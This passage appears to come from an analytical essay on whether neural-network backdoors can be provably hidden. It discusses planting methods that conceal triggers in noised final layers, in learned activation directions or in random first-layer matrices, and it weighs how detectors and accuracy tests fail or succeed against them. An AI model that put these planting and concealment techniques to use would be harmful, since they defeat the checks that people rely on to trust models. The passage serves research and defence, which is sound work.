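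Attackers don't face the same limit, because they don't need a method that always works. A gradient attack calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues needed only one such calculation per image to fool their digit classifiers. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network on the original and altered images, but the defender learns very little from a failed one, since another method might succeed. If every robust network had a short, easily checked proof of its robustness, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

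Hardness could also help a defender by making adversarial examples hard for attackers to find. To protect a deployed network, it would have to make the search hard for that network and for most of its inputs, which is average-case hardness. NP-completeness does not guarantee this, and the gradient attacks show that the search is often easy. Robustness based on hardness requires classification tasks designed for the purpose.

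Someone planting a backdoor is in a better position because they choose the network. They need only one distribution that they can sample and that no efficient defence can handle, even if every other network is easy to defend. A defender who controls training could also choose an architecture that is easy to verify, but a defender who receives a finished model cannot.

### Why an NP-hard problem can make a weak cipher

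Cipher designers also choose their instances, and one early case shows how the choice can go wrong. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the subset sum (or knapsack) problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete in general but easy if each number in the list is larger than all the earlier ones combined, as in 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. If the total is 23, for example, 30 is too large, and 14 must be included because the smaller numbers add up to only 12. That leaves 9, which requires the 7 and then the 2.

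Merkle and Hellman disguised an easy list as a hard one. The receiver might multiply each number in the easy list by 17, keep the remainder after division by 61, and publish the results, 34, 51, 58, 55 and 22. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the sender adds the first, third and fourth published numbers and transmits the sum, 147. An eavesdropper has to work out which published numbers add up to 147, and the list has no obvious pattern. The receiver multiplies 147 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and keeps the remainder after division by 61. This gives 23, which the receiver can decode using the easy list.

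In 1982 Adi Shamir broke the basic cipher with a polynomial-time attack. The attack finds a multiplier and modulus, not necessarily the receiver's, that turn the published numbers back into an easy list. It doesn't solve subset sum in general, which remains hard. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an OpenAI model, lists an algorithm for subset sum that takes on the order of 2^(0.49n) steps for n numbers, which is more than 500 trillion for 100 numbers.

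NP-completeness implied that hard lists existed if P ≠ NP, but receivers using Merkle and Hellman's cipher always drew their lists from a distribution of disguised easy ones, and the disguise left detectable structure. An attacker who hid a backdoor behind the same cipher would have made the same mistake. An attacker who can choose the network still needs evidence that the distribution they sample from is hard, and the NP-completeness of some broader problem doesn't provide it.

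### How LWE connects typical instances to the hardest ones

Learning with errors (LWE) has the guarantee that the knapsack cipher lacked, because a worst-case-to-average-case reduction links random LWE instances to the hardest instances of lattice problems.

A simple part of the argument shows that no LWE secret is much harder to find than a typical one. In the earlier example, modulo 17, the secret numbers were 3 and 5, and one equation had coefficients 4 and 7 and the result 14. Someone who doesn't know the secret can pick two random shifts, say 6 and 1, and add 4 × 6 + 7 × 1 = 31 to the result. This gives 45, which is 11 modulo 17. The new equation is valid for the secret numbers 9 and 6, with the same coefficients and the same error. Applying the same shifts to every equation replaces the original secret with a uniformly random one.

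A method that works on even a small fraction of secrets can be made to work on all of them by trying it with different random shifts. If it works for only 1% of secrets, trying 500 shifts gives a better than 99% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Subtracting the shift from that attempt's answer recovers the original secret, which can be checked against the published equations.

Regev's 2005 reduction connects these random equations to lattices. It starts with an arbitrary lattice and a target point close to it, and tries to find the nearest lattice point. The reduction draws random points from a related lattice, using a wide bell-shaped distribution, and turns them into LWE equations whose secret helps identify the nearest point. Because the distribution is wide, the coefficients are almost perfectly uniform for any starting lattice. A method that solves typical LWE equations will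 therefore solve these too, even if they came from the hardest lattice. A quantum step then uses the answers to draw points from a narrower distribution, and repeating the process leads to short lattice vectors.

The lattice problems behind LWE are probably not NP-hard. LWE relies on the hardness of approximating short distances to within fairly large polynomial factors, and if that were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP. The knapsack cipher was based on an NP-hard problem, but LWE is a more trustworthy basis for cryptography because its reduction applies to the instances that people actually generate.

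A reduction of this kind would also establish claim C. It would have to turn every instance of some hard problem into networks distributed like those that ordinary training produces, so that an efficient defence for trained networks would solve the problem. The signature checker and the random-feature backdoors instead turn hard problems into networks that a planter has designed.

### Whether recent algorithms weaken the assumptions

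The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has had a small effect on LWE. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive an attack on versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. The attack relies on a theorem from the refutation and takes slightly less than exponential time when the secret consists of zeros and ones and the errors are sufficiently small. It would overtake existing attacks only at astronomical sizes, if at all. CIRG likewise describes the classical attacks that use the refutation as "slightly subexponential" and says they target structured lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof relies on lattices without that structure.

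*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for LWE without extra structure that runs in time 2 raised to a power proportional to n/ln ln n. This improves on exponential time only very gradually, since ln ln n is about 2.6 when n is a million. The algorithm also needs either errors smaller than any fixed power of n or a modulus larger than any fixed power of n. Regev's reduction from lattice problems with polynomial approximation factors uses a polynomial modulus and errors of at least about √n, so Hu's algorithm doesn't cover that case. Even if it did, it wouldn't contradict the assumption behind the backdoor proofs, which is only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

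Planted clique has no reduction like Regev's. The evidence that it is hard is that decades of effort have produced no efficient method and that several broad families of algorithms provably fail. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) lists these families, which include methods based on low-degree polynomials and on statistical queries.

Searching all groups of slightly more than 2 log₂ n people finds a planted clique in roughly n^(log n) steps, which is quasi-polynomial rather than exponential. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) still bases public-key encryption on the problem, even though it appeared after the refutation. Its version of the conjecture is that for some clique size n^δ, with δ below ½, and some α between 0 and 1, no algorithm of size n^((log n)^α) can tell a graph with a planted clique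 from a random one with an advantage above ⅓. This assumes more about running time than the backdoors need, since they require only that polynomial-time tests fail. But it allows a much larger advantage than the backdoors do, so it wouldn't by itself make them undetectable.

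## The clean reference model against which undetectability is defined

The clean models in the detection game come from a reference distribution, which Goldwasser and colleagues define as the output of a stated training algorithm. By that standard, they don't count an earlier construction by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon as undetectable, because its models are obfuscated programs that don't look like the output of natural training.

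For random features, the reference distribution is known because the algorithm draws the hidden weights from it. For a network trained on real data, nobody can write down a formula for the probability of a particular set of weights or for how the weights depend on one another. Anyone with the data and enough computing power can still sample from the distribution by training again with fresh random numbers.

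### Why this blocks the proofs

A proof of undetectability turns an instance of a hard problem into a network. If the instance contains nothing planted, the network must have the same distribution as a clean one. Otherwise a test might use the difference to tell the networks apart without solving the hard problem. Random-feature networks meet this requirement easily, because the vectors in a sparse PCA instance can serve directly as hidden weights. Nobody knows how to turn such vectors into weights that look as if gradient descent had produced them.

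An attacker can avoid this problem by planting the backdoor before training. Suppose the attacker hides a secret direction in the starting weights of a deep network and then trains every layer honestly. As in the proof for random features, a test that detects the backdoor in the finished network would also give a test for the starting weights, so if the backdoor is undetectable in the starting weights, it is undetectable in the finished network too. But training moves the weights, so the trigger may no longer work. An attacker who edits a finished network can make sure that the trigger works, but must then hide the edit among trained weights.

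Two papers from May 2026 take this second approach with image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues replace the unknown distribution of trained weights with one they can describe, so they can prove a theorem. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, keep the unknown distribution and offer a conjecture.

### A pretrained classifier with added noise

Choudhary and colleagues start from an honestly trained classifier and add independent Gaussian noise to some of the weights in its last layers. The noised network is their clean reference. The backdoored network has the same kind of noise plus a planted change along a secret sparse direction.

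A tester who knows the original weights can subtract them from the network's weights. What remains is either pure noise or noise with extra variance in one unknown sparse direction, and deciding between these is the sparse PCA detection problem. Any efficient test that told noised networks from backdoored ones would therefore solve sparse PCA detection. The proof covers several layers by switching them from noised to backdoored one at a time. If every efficient test has an advantage of at most ε at each switch, its total advantage over L layers is at most Lε.

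Hardly anyone distributes networks with deliberately noised weights, so this reference needs a justification. Choudhary and colleagues justify it with a notion they call functional cleanliness. A classifier is functionally clean if it performs its intended task on ordinary inputs and isn't susceptible to a trigger planted by an attacker. Any classifier that gives the same label as a clean one on every input is also clean. The noised network behaves identically to the original, so a detector that accepts the original should accept the noised version too. A detector that can't distinguish noised networks from backdoored ones must either miss the backdoors or reject harmless networks.

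This argument requires that the noise leave the labels unchanged. A classifier scores each category and picks the one with the highest score, and its margin on an input is the gap between the top two scores. If those scores are 9 and 5, the margin is 4, and noise that moves each score by less than 2 can't change the label. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the original network has a margin of at least γ on nearly all ordinary inputs, and that the noise moves each score by less than γ/2. The noised network therefore gives the original label on nearly all ordinary inputs.

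That is weaker than giving the same label on every input, and the difference matters because an image with a trigger isn't an ordinary input. The margin assumption allows the original network to classify most triggered images correctly but with tiny margins, and the noise could then change many of the answers.

Choudhary and colleagues' measurements suggest that it rarely happens. The noised networks agreed with the originals on between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images, depending on the network and dataset. Triggers made for the backdoored networks also worked about equally often on the original and noised ones. They worked most often on a small convolutional network for images of house numbers, at rates of 28.6% for the originals and 29.0% for the noised versions. These checks cover only the attackers' own triggers and not every possible trigger, as the definition requires.

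### The accuracy loss

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network, the larger convolutional network ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). They repeated each of the nine combinations of architecture and dataset with ten random seeds. On CIFAR-10, the triggers made the networks assign between 93.5% and 99.6% of images to the attacker's chosen category. Average success on the other datasets ranged from 60.8% to 95.5%.

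They then ran three existing detectors on the backdoored and noised networks. The mean advantage was 0.12, which they describe as close to random guessing. The true advantage may be even smaller, because they averaged absolute differences between detection rates, and with only ten networks of each kind per combination, these differences are rarely zero. A detector that flags 30% of both kinds at random would score about 0.16 on average.

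Across the nine combinations, the detector Neural Cleanse flagged a total of 30 of the 90 backdoored networks and 31 of the 90 noised ones. FeatureRE flagged almost all the small convolutional networks, backdoored or not, and none of the others. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored networks and 15 noised ones, so it may have picked up a weak signal.

Simply measuring accuracy would have worked better as a test. Choudhary and colleagues summarise the drop in accuracy from the backdoor as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, though their averages for the nine combinations range from 0.2 to 9.1. Adding noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.24 points. On SVHN, the noised ResNet-18 networks averaged 94.3% accuracy (with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds), while the backdoored ones averaged 85.2% (with a standard deviation of 5.2). A tester who rejected every network below 93% would probably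 catch most of the backdoored ones and hardly ever reject a noised one. A few hundred labelled images are enough to detect a nine-point drop.

A client who doesn't know how accurate the network should be might not notice a drop in accuracy, but the theorem is supposed to hold against testers who have the original weights and can measure the original accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues' definition of a successful backdoor allows accuracy to fall by a small constant amount. Any constant drop relative to the reference is detectable with enough test images, so a backdoor that uses this allowance can't also be undetectable. The Vision Transformers come closest to meeting both requirements, with accuracy losses of 0.2 to 1.4 points.

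These results don't contradict the theorem, because the tested networks don't satisfy its hardness condition. The condition requires θ, the ratio of the planted variance to the noise variance, to be well below k√(log d / t). Here k is the number of non-zero coordinates in the secret direction, d is the dimension, and t is the number of altered weight vectors. For ResNet-18 on the ten-category datasets, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so θ must be well below 17. In the experiments, θ was at least 419 times k, or about 9,200.

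At that level, the noise does little to hide the planted change. The noise has variance 1 in each of 512 coordinates, for a total of 512, while the planted change adds about 9,200, or 18 times as much. A tester with the original weights could subtract them and recognise the backdoor from the size of the remainder, without searching for a sparse direction. The other two architectures also exceed the limit, with θ at least 128 times k for the small convolutional network and 337 times k for the Vision Transformer. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the ratio of θ to k doesn't grow with the dimension, which they consider compatible with an asymptotic condition, but this is little evidence about networks of the sizes they tested.

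The theorem shows that a sufficiently faint change is hard to find. The experiments use a much stronger change, which makes a trigger work and which three existing detectors mostly miss. None of the tested networks has a change that is both faint enough for the theorem to apply and strong enough for a reliable trigger.

### The objection that noised weights aren't natural

Even if a backdoor met the hardness condition, the choice of reference model would still be disputable. Eggen and colleagues object that the noised weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. They also point out that the proof assumes ReLU units, which many modern networks have replaced with smoother functions.

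The objection about noise matters in practice because a detector could reject every network whose weights appear to contain added noise, whether or not it has a backdoor. Under functional cleanliness this detector is unsound, because it rejects harmless networks. But if honest developers don't distribute noised networks, these false alarms do no harm.

Such a detector might be feasible, since training leaves structure in the weights that independent noise would disturb. For example, gradient descent tends to move the weights to where the gradient is small, and random noise moves them away again. A tester with the training data could check whether the gradient is suspiciously large. Whether this works depends on how much noise was added and how completely the network was trained. Choudhary and colleagues' detection results don't show whether such a detector is possible, because they compare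 backdoored networks only with noised ones. Their argument that the results carry over to the original networks relies on the original and noised networks giving nearly the same labels, which isn't enough if the detector reads the weights.

The objection would no longer apply if no efficient test could tell noised weights from ordinary trained ones. A backdoored network that was indistinguishable from noised ones would then be indistinguishable from trained ones too. Closeness in total variation between noised and trained weights would be more than enough. Choudhary and colleagues don't claim that noised and trained weights are indistinguishable, and their definition explicitly allows the reference to differ from anything a training algorithm produces.

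### Hiding a change in directions the network has learned

Eggen and colleagues increase variance along a direction that the network has already learned, without adding noise or choosing the direction at random. A network that distinguishes two categories must represent the difference somewhere in its internal activations. A simple linear classifier trained on those activations can find a direction, called a concept activation vector, that leads from one category to the other.

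Eggen and colleagues treat detection as a test between two hypotheses about a layer's weights. Under the clean hypothesis, the weights come from the distribution that honest training produces, with some covariance S. Under the other, the covariance is S′ + θννᵀ, where S′ is a modified version of S, ν is the learned direction and θ is the strength of the planted change. The tester sees the weights of a single network. Eggen and colleagues assume that the tester also knows θ and can estimate ν, but still conjecture that for some settings of the attack, no practical test can reject the clean hypothesis with a useful probability of success.

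The hardness of sparse PCA can't support this conjecture, because sparse PCA is hard only when the secret direction is unknown. If the clean weights were independent normal numbers with variance 1, a tester who knew the secret direction ν would only have to measure the variance along it. With 1,000 weight vectors and θ = 1, the measured variance would be about 2 instead of 1, with a random error of less than 0.1. Any difficulty in Eggen and colleagues' version must come from not knowing what variance an honestly trained network would have in that direction.

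They argue that trained networks already contain many directions with unusually high variance. In purely random weights, as in the earlier sparse PCA example, chance can raise the measured variance in some direction to about four times its true value, so a value well above that would be evidence of a planted direction. In trained weights, such a value could equally reflect something the network learned from the data, so a detector that flagged every such direction would raise many false alarms.

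The argument is plausible, but it assumes the tester can't train clean networks for comparison. Eggen and colleagues defend this assumption for clients who outsource training because they lack the data, expertise or computing power. Someone who has the data and the training procedure could train a few dozen networks and measure the variance along the corresponding direction in each. A value far outside that range in the suspect network would be evidence of tampering. The directions vary between training runs, which would make the comparison noisier, but Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that directions representing similar concepts aren't random relative to one another.

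They acknowledge that they have no proof that detection is hard. They can't give a range of θ for which it should be hard, and offer only the intuition that smaller values are safer for the attacker. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of the distribution of trained weights, which they call an open problem.

Their experiments used ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue). In each of 16 tests, the trigger was meant to make the network mistake one category for another. It succeeded on 85% to 100% of images when the network was backdoored, and Neural Cleanse didn't detect the backdoor in any test. However, the same triggers often worked on the clean networks too. Average success across the 16 tests was 93% with the backdoor and 53% without it.

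The backdoor's contribution varied widely. In one test on blood cell images with the Vision Transformer, the trigger never worked on the clean network but worked on 89% of images in the backdoored one. In a test on tissue images with the same architecture, the trigger already worked on 96% of images in the clean network, and the backdoor raised this to 100%. When the backdoor adds so little, the two networks may be hard to distinguish, but the attacker also gains little by planting it.

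Eggen and colleagues call the reduction in accuracy on ordinary images minimal, and for the Vision Transformer it was at most 3 percentage points. For ResNet-18, however, it reached 9 points in one tissue test, where accuracy fell from 93% to 84%. A client with no clean network for comparison might accept 84%, but anyone who knew what the architecture normally achieves on that dataset would have reason to investigate.

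### When a planted feature is also a natural one

If trained networks already contain directions that work as backdoors, a detector may have no consistent definition of a backdoor to rely on. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make this argument about attacks on training data in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. In networks trained on the altered collection, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the answer towards "cat".

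A dataset in which some cats happened to wear hats could have had the same effect. An attacker may not need to alter the data, because ordinary ImageNet training already produces networks that an attacker can push towards the answer "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish planted triggers from natural features. More computing time wouldn't help, because the same data could have arisen either way.

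Similarly, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that finished networks can contain natural counterparts to most kinds of injected backdoor even when nobody has tampered with their training. One such counterpart is activated by a small patch on the image.

Choudhary and colleagues describe functional cleanliness as a purely behavioural condition, but their definition refers to a trigger that an attacker planted, which is a fact about the network's history. Two networks could give the same label on every input, one because someone planted a trigger and the other by accident. Choudhary and colleagues' rule requires the same verdict for both. That makes sense for a client who wants to know whether the network is safe to use, but an investigator couldn't use the rule to find out whether the supplier cheated.

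In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a related statistical result. No detection method works against all attackers without using information about them, unless the data can take only a very small number of distinct values. They add that this doesn't rule out detection in specific scenarios, where existing methods have succeeded.

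Success in those scenarios depends on an assumption that an attacker may be able to violate if they know it. Khaddaj and colleagues give several cases. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal activations, but attackers have designed poisoned examples that don't. Others assume that the trigger is small, but the hats are not.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example that contains it changes the network's output on other examples that contain it. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger than the planted one, an attacker could use the natural feature as a more effective trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

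In each of eight experiments on CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues estimated these strengths by training 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data. Before the defence, networks trained on the poisoned data correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images carrying the trigger. After they removed the most suspicious examples and retrained, the networks correctly classified 83% to 85% of these images in every experiment, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

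The assumption initially failed in one experiment, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images. Subsets half the size of the dataset already contained so many poisoned examples that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets solved the problem. The method needs the training data, so it doesn't help a client who receives only the finished weights.

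### What each reference buys and costs

When the reference is a network with normally distributed random weights, the proof is complete, but it covers only networks whose hidden weights are not trained. Using a noised network as the reference extends the proof to the last layers of deep networks, and the proof holds even if the tester has the original weights. However, it shows only that a detector that rejects backdoored networks must also reject clean noised networks at about the same rate. A defender can accept this if no honest supplier provides noised networks.

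Undetectability would be far more damaging to defenders if the reference were ordinary trained weights, because the false alarms would fall on models that people use. For deep networks edited after training, the only support so far for this kind of undetectability is a conjecture and a set of failed detection attempts. The proofs by Choudhary and colleagues do not rule out a detector that works on ordinary trained networks and fails only on deliberately noised ones.

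## Hard problems inside networks with random weights

Training starts from random weights that nobody designs, so if a task is hard on nearly all networks with random weights, nobody had to plant a hard problem in them. Only some tasks are hard in this way. In most random networks that theorists have studied, a single gradient step finds an ordinary adversarial example. But for large enough networks, finding two different inputs that a random layer maps to almost the same output is as hard as the lattice problems behind LWE.

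### Inputs that collide

An invariance-based adversarial example is the reverse of an ordinary one: a large change in the input that hardly affects the output. An attacker might use one to get an altered file past a system that is supposed to notice alterations. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa call two different inputs δ-colliding if the network's outputs on them are at most δ apart. Their main theorem covers networks that meet three constraints:

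- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of independent normal random numbers, which turns n inputs into a smaller number m of outputs. Training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they can neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

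Collisions would be easy to find if inputs could be any real numbers. Two inputs x and x + v collide in the first layer when Av is close to zero, and because A has fewer rows than columns, solving linear equations gives a nonzero v for which Av is exactly zero. But the entries of that v are generally fractions. With 784 inputs, rounding them to whole numbers shifts each output by about 8, compared with about 1 for changing a single pixel by one grey level. To get a smaller shift than that, an attacker must find a nonzero v with whole-number entries that brings all m entries of Av close to zero.

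That is a lattice problem. Bogdanov, Rosen, Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan had earlier found it intractable for random matrices, assuming that worst-case lattice problems are hard. The matrix is very similar to a hash function Miklós Ajtai built from lattices in 1996, except that Ajtai's arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo q.

The bi-Lipschitz constraint stops the later layers from adding easy collisions. An ordinary ReLU would add them because it maps both −1 and −5 to 0. The theorem instead uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01 and so keeps them distinct.

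### Planting a collision

To plant a backdoor, the trainer picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and then draws the rows of A from the normal distribution on the condition that each row's dot product with z is close to zero. Adding z to any input therefore barely changes the first layer's outputs, and the later layers can't magnify the difference much. The trainer does the rest of the training honestly. Like the cosine backdoor, this one is easy to replicate.

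The planting leaves little trace because random matrices have such lists anyway. For a typical z, each row's sum is around √n in size. For small κ, the probability that all m sums are smaller than κ√n in size is about (0.8κ)^m. Since there are 2ⁿ possible lists, a random matrix should have at least one that works as long as κ is above roughly 2^(−n/m). Planting favours matrices with many such lists, so a matrix with 10% more than the average is 10% more likely to come up. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove that when m is much smaller than n, nearly all random matrices have close to the average number, so the bias is slight.

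The paper's Theorem 7 gives two bounds, stated here without logarithmic factors. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most of order √(m/n). The backdoor's strength, meaning the key holder's advantage over efficient outsiders, is at least of order 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how much the later layers distort distances.

Suppose the first layer compresses a million inputs to a thousand outputs. Then √(m/n) is about 0.03, and 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Dividing by √(nm), which is about 32,000, makes almost no difference. Each leaky ReLU layer with a slope of 0.01 can reduce the strength by another factor of 100, but 30 such layers would still leave a strength of more than 10²³⁰ if the weight matrices caused no further distortion.

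The distance of 0.03 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa require only that it shrink to zero as the network grows, which is weaker than the usual standard for statistical undetectability. They also prove that their bound is nearly the best possible. Each planted row has almost no variation along z, so the squares of its weights add up to slightly less, on average, than those of an ordinary random row. A test that sums the squares of all the weights, like the one that works against the sparse PCA backdoor, therefore has an advantage of order √(m/n).

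### What this implies for honest networks

The theorem also applies to networks that nobody has tampered with. At a total variation distance of 0.03, at least 97% of them must contain collisions as close as the planted ones. No efficient algorithm can find these collisions if the lattice assumption holds.

The proof of hardness runs in the opposite direction to those for the other backdoors. It first uses the lattice reduction to show that collisions are hard to find for honest matrices, then extends this result to planted ones. An algorithm that found collisions in 1% of planted networks would also find them in at least about 0.01% of honest ones, which the lattice assumption rules out.

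Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa conclude that natural networks "inherently possess cryptographic properties". They find this surprising because cryptographic functions usually require careful design, and a minor change in implementation can destroy their security. Their random matrix is also a natural choice. Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that random projections roughly preserve the distances between data points, and people use them to compress data.

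This is good evidence that a useful component can be hard to analyse even if nobody designed it to be. But "natural" here means that the weights are random and frozen. The hardness comes entirely from a matrix that learns nothing from the data, and the bi-Lipschitz constraint ensures that the other layers can't remove it, whatever they learn.

### The guarantee at the size of the experiments

To check that a network could meet the constraints and still learn, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The frozen first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 outputs, and an extra penalty during training kept the later layers close to distance-preserving. The network turned each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A linear classifier on these embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most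 about 84% for purely linear models.

The asymptotic guarantee means little at this size. With n = 784 and m = 256, √(m/n) is about 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is about 8. Dividing 8 by √(nm), which is 448, gives a backdoor strength below 0.02, even before allowing for distortion in the later layers, and a useful backdoor needs a strength above 1. The theorem omits constant factors, so these numbers aren't exact bounds, but they give no assurance that the backdoor is either strong or hidden. The sum of squared weights would be about 256 lower in a planted matrix than in an honest one, with a random variation of about 630, so a test based on that sum would have an advantage of about 0.16.

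A counting argument shows that honest networks of this size still contain close collisions. There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or 2⁶²⁷², possible images, and for nearly all of them each first-layer output falls within a range about 20,000 wide. Dividing each of the 256 ranges into 2²⁴ equal steps gives 2⁶¹⁴⁴ cells. Since there are far more images than cells, two images must share a cell, and their outputs then differ by at most about 0.001 in every position. That difference is hundreds of times smaller than the effect of changing one pixel by one grey level. The lattice reduction shows that finding such a pair becomes infeasible as the network grows, but it doesn't give an estimate of how long the search would take at this size.

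It's also unclear how much harm the planted collisions could do. Changing every pixel by one grey level is invisible, so a network should treat the two images alike. In their demonstration, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa therefore added a scaled-up version of z to a picture of an ankle boot. The network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than to a picture of another ankle boot. The trigger worked, but the network didn't mistake the boot for anything else. They also had to make the images greyer to keep the altered pixels within range, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

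A separate experiment compared the key with three competing algorithms on a single random layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. On the scale Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report, the planted vector changed the output by between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best vectors from the other algorithms changed it by between 0.03 and 0.36. The key holder's collisions were therefore closer than the other algorithms' by a factor of roughly 100 million or more.

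These planted collisions are much closer than the theorem allows. By the earlier formula, an honest matrix with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has a chance below 10⁻⁷⁰ of having any list of +1s and −1s that works as well. A tester with unlimited time could therefore recognise the planted matrix by searching every list. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa acknowledge that statistical undetectability fails at such strengths, and suggest that computational undetectability may still hold. Each row of one planted matrix passed a standard test of whether its entries were normally distributed. But the experiment provides no evidence about collisions in honest matrices, which almost certainly have no collisions of this kind that are as close.

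Even computational undetectability is doubtful at this size, because the three competing algorithms didn't include lattice reduction, the obvious attack. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa tried LLL, the classic lattice-reduction algorithm, on matrices with up to 50 inputs. With ten inputs for every three outputs, it missed the planted vector as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). They expect rounding errors to defeat it on anything larger, but software can run LLL with as many digits as it needs. By a rough estimate, the planted vector in the lattice for the matrix with 30 outputs is about 200 times shorter than any unrelated vector, and in 100 dimensions LLL can usually find a vector that is ten times shorter. Their smaller tests were less favourable to LLL than this estimate, so someone would have to run the attack to find out whether it works. The asymptotic theorem doesn't depend on the outcome.

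### Ordinary adversarial examples are easy to find

As the 1,000-pixel example in the first section showed, tiny changes add up in a linear classifier. If the weights are random and scaled so that d inputs of typical size 1 give an output of around 1, moving the input a distance of 1 or 2 up or down the gradient usually flips the answer. This is well under 1% of the input's length for a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs, since that length is about √d, or 388. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that for a random linear classifier this distance, of order ‖x‖/√d for an input x of length ‖x‖, is essentially the smallest possible.

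Several theorems extend this to random networks. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. They proved that for any given non-zero input x of dimension d and almost all choices of weights, following the gradient in very small steps flips the network's answer within a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those on which some other classifier would be robust.

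Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in a random network with a single hidden layer. For smooth activation functions, the theorem holds for any large enough width that grows more slowly than exponentially in the input dimension d. For ReLUs, the width must be at least of order d(log d)² and below roughly exp(d^0.24). The proof shows that the gradient hardly changes within a distance much smaller than √d, so the network behaves like a linear classifier over the short distance required for the attack.

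Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks with up to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a step of suitable size flipped the answer on all 10,000 samples. Deeper networks also reached 100%, but only at larger sizes. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the same direction works across inputs. It is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the unit's output weight. This direction works much like the secret vector in the cosine backdoor, but anyone who can read the weights can compute it.

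Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, provided that the narrowest layer isn't too narrow compared with the widest. This condition is met if each layer's width is at most some fixed power of every other layer's width. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader class of activation functions. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

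These results concern fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Image classifiers are more often convolutional, applying the same small set of weights at every position. Daniely and Mehalel prove that, with a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step also works in random convolutional networks, at the same distance of order ‖x‖/√d when most input values aren't close to zero. They assume a fixed number of layers whose widths don't grow too much from one to the next. Their theorem covers smooth versions of the ReLU, and they conjecture that it extends to the ReLU itself.

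Very deep networks are an exception. Bartlett and colleagues show that when the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it's also useless as a classifier. Montanari and Wu consider a very deep random network that gives each answer on a substantial share of inputs. High-dimensional geometry implies that this network would have adversarial examples, but its output would vary more erratically with the input, and they expect a single gradient step to be less likely to find them. More steps or another method might still work. If ordinary adversarial examples are hard to find in any random networks, it's probably in networks like these.

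To flip an answer, the attacker has to push one number past zero, and the gradient shows which way to go. Producing a collision is harder because hundreds of numbers have to almost cancel at once using only whole-number steps, and the gradient is little help in choosing among exponentially many combinations. Average-case hardness in random networks is therefore real, but it applies to finding collisions, not to finding the small perturbations that most robustness research studies.

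### Which constraints trained networks meet

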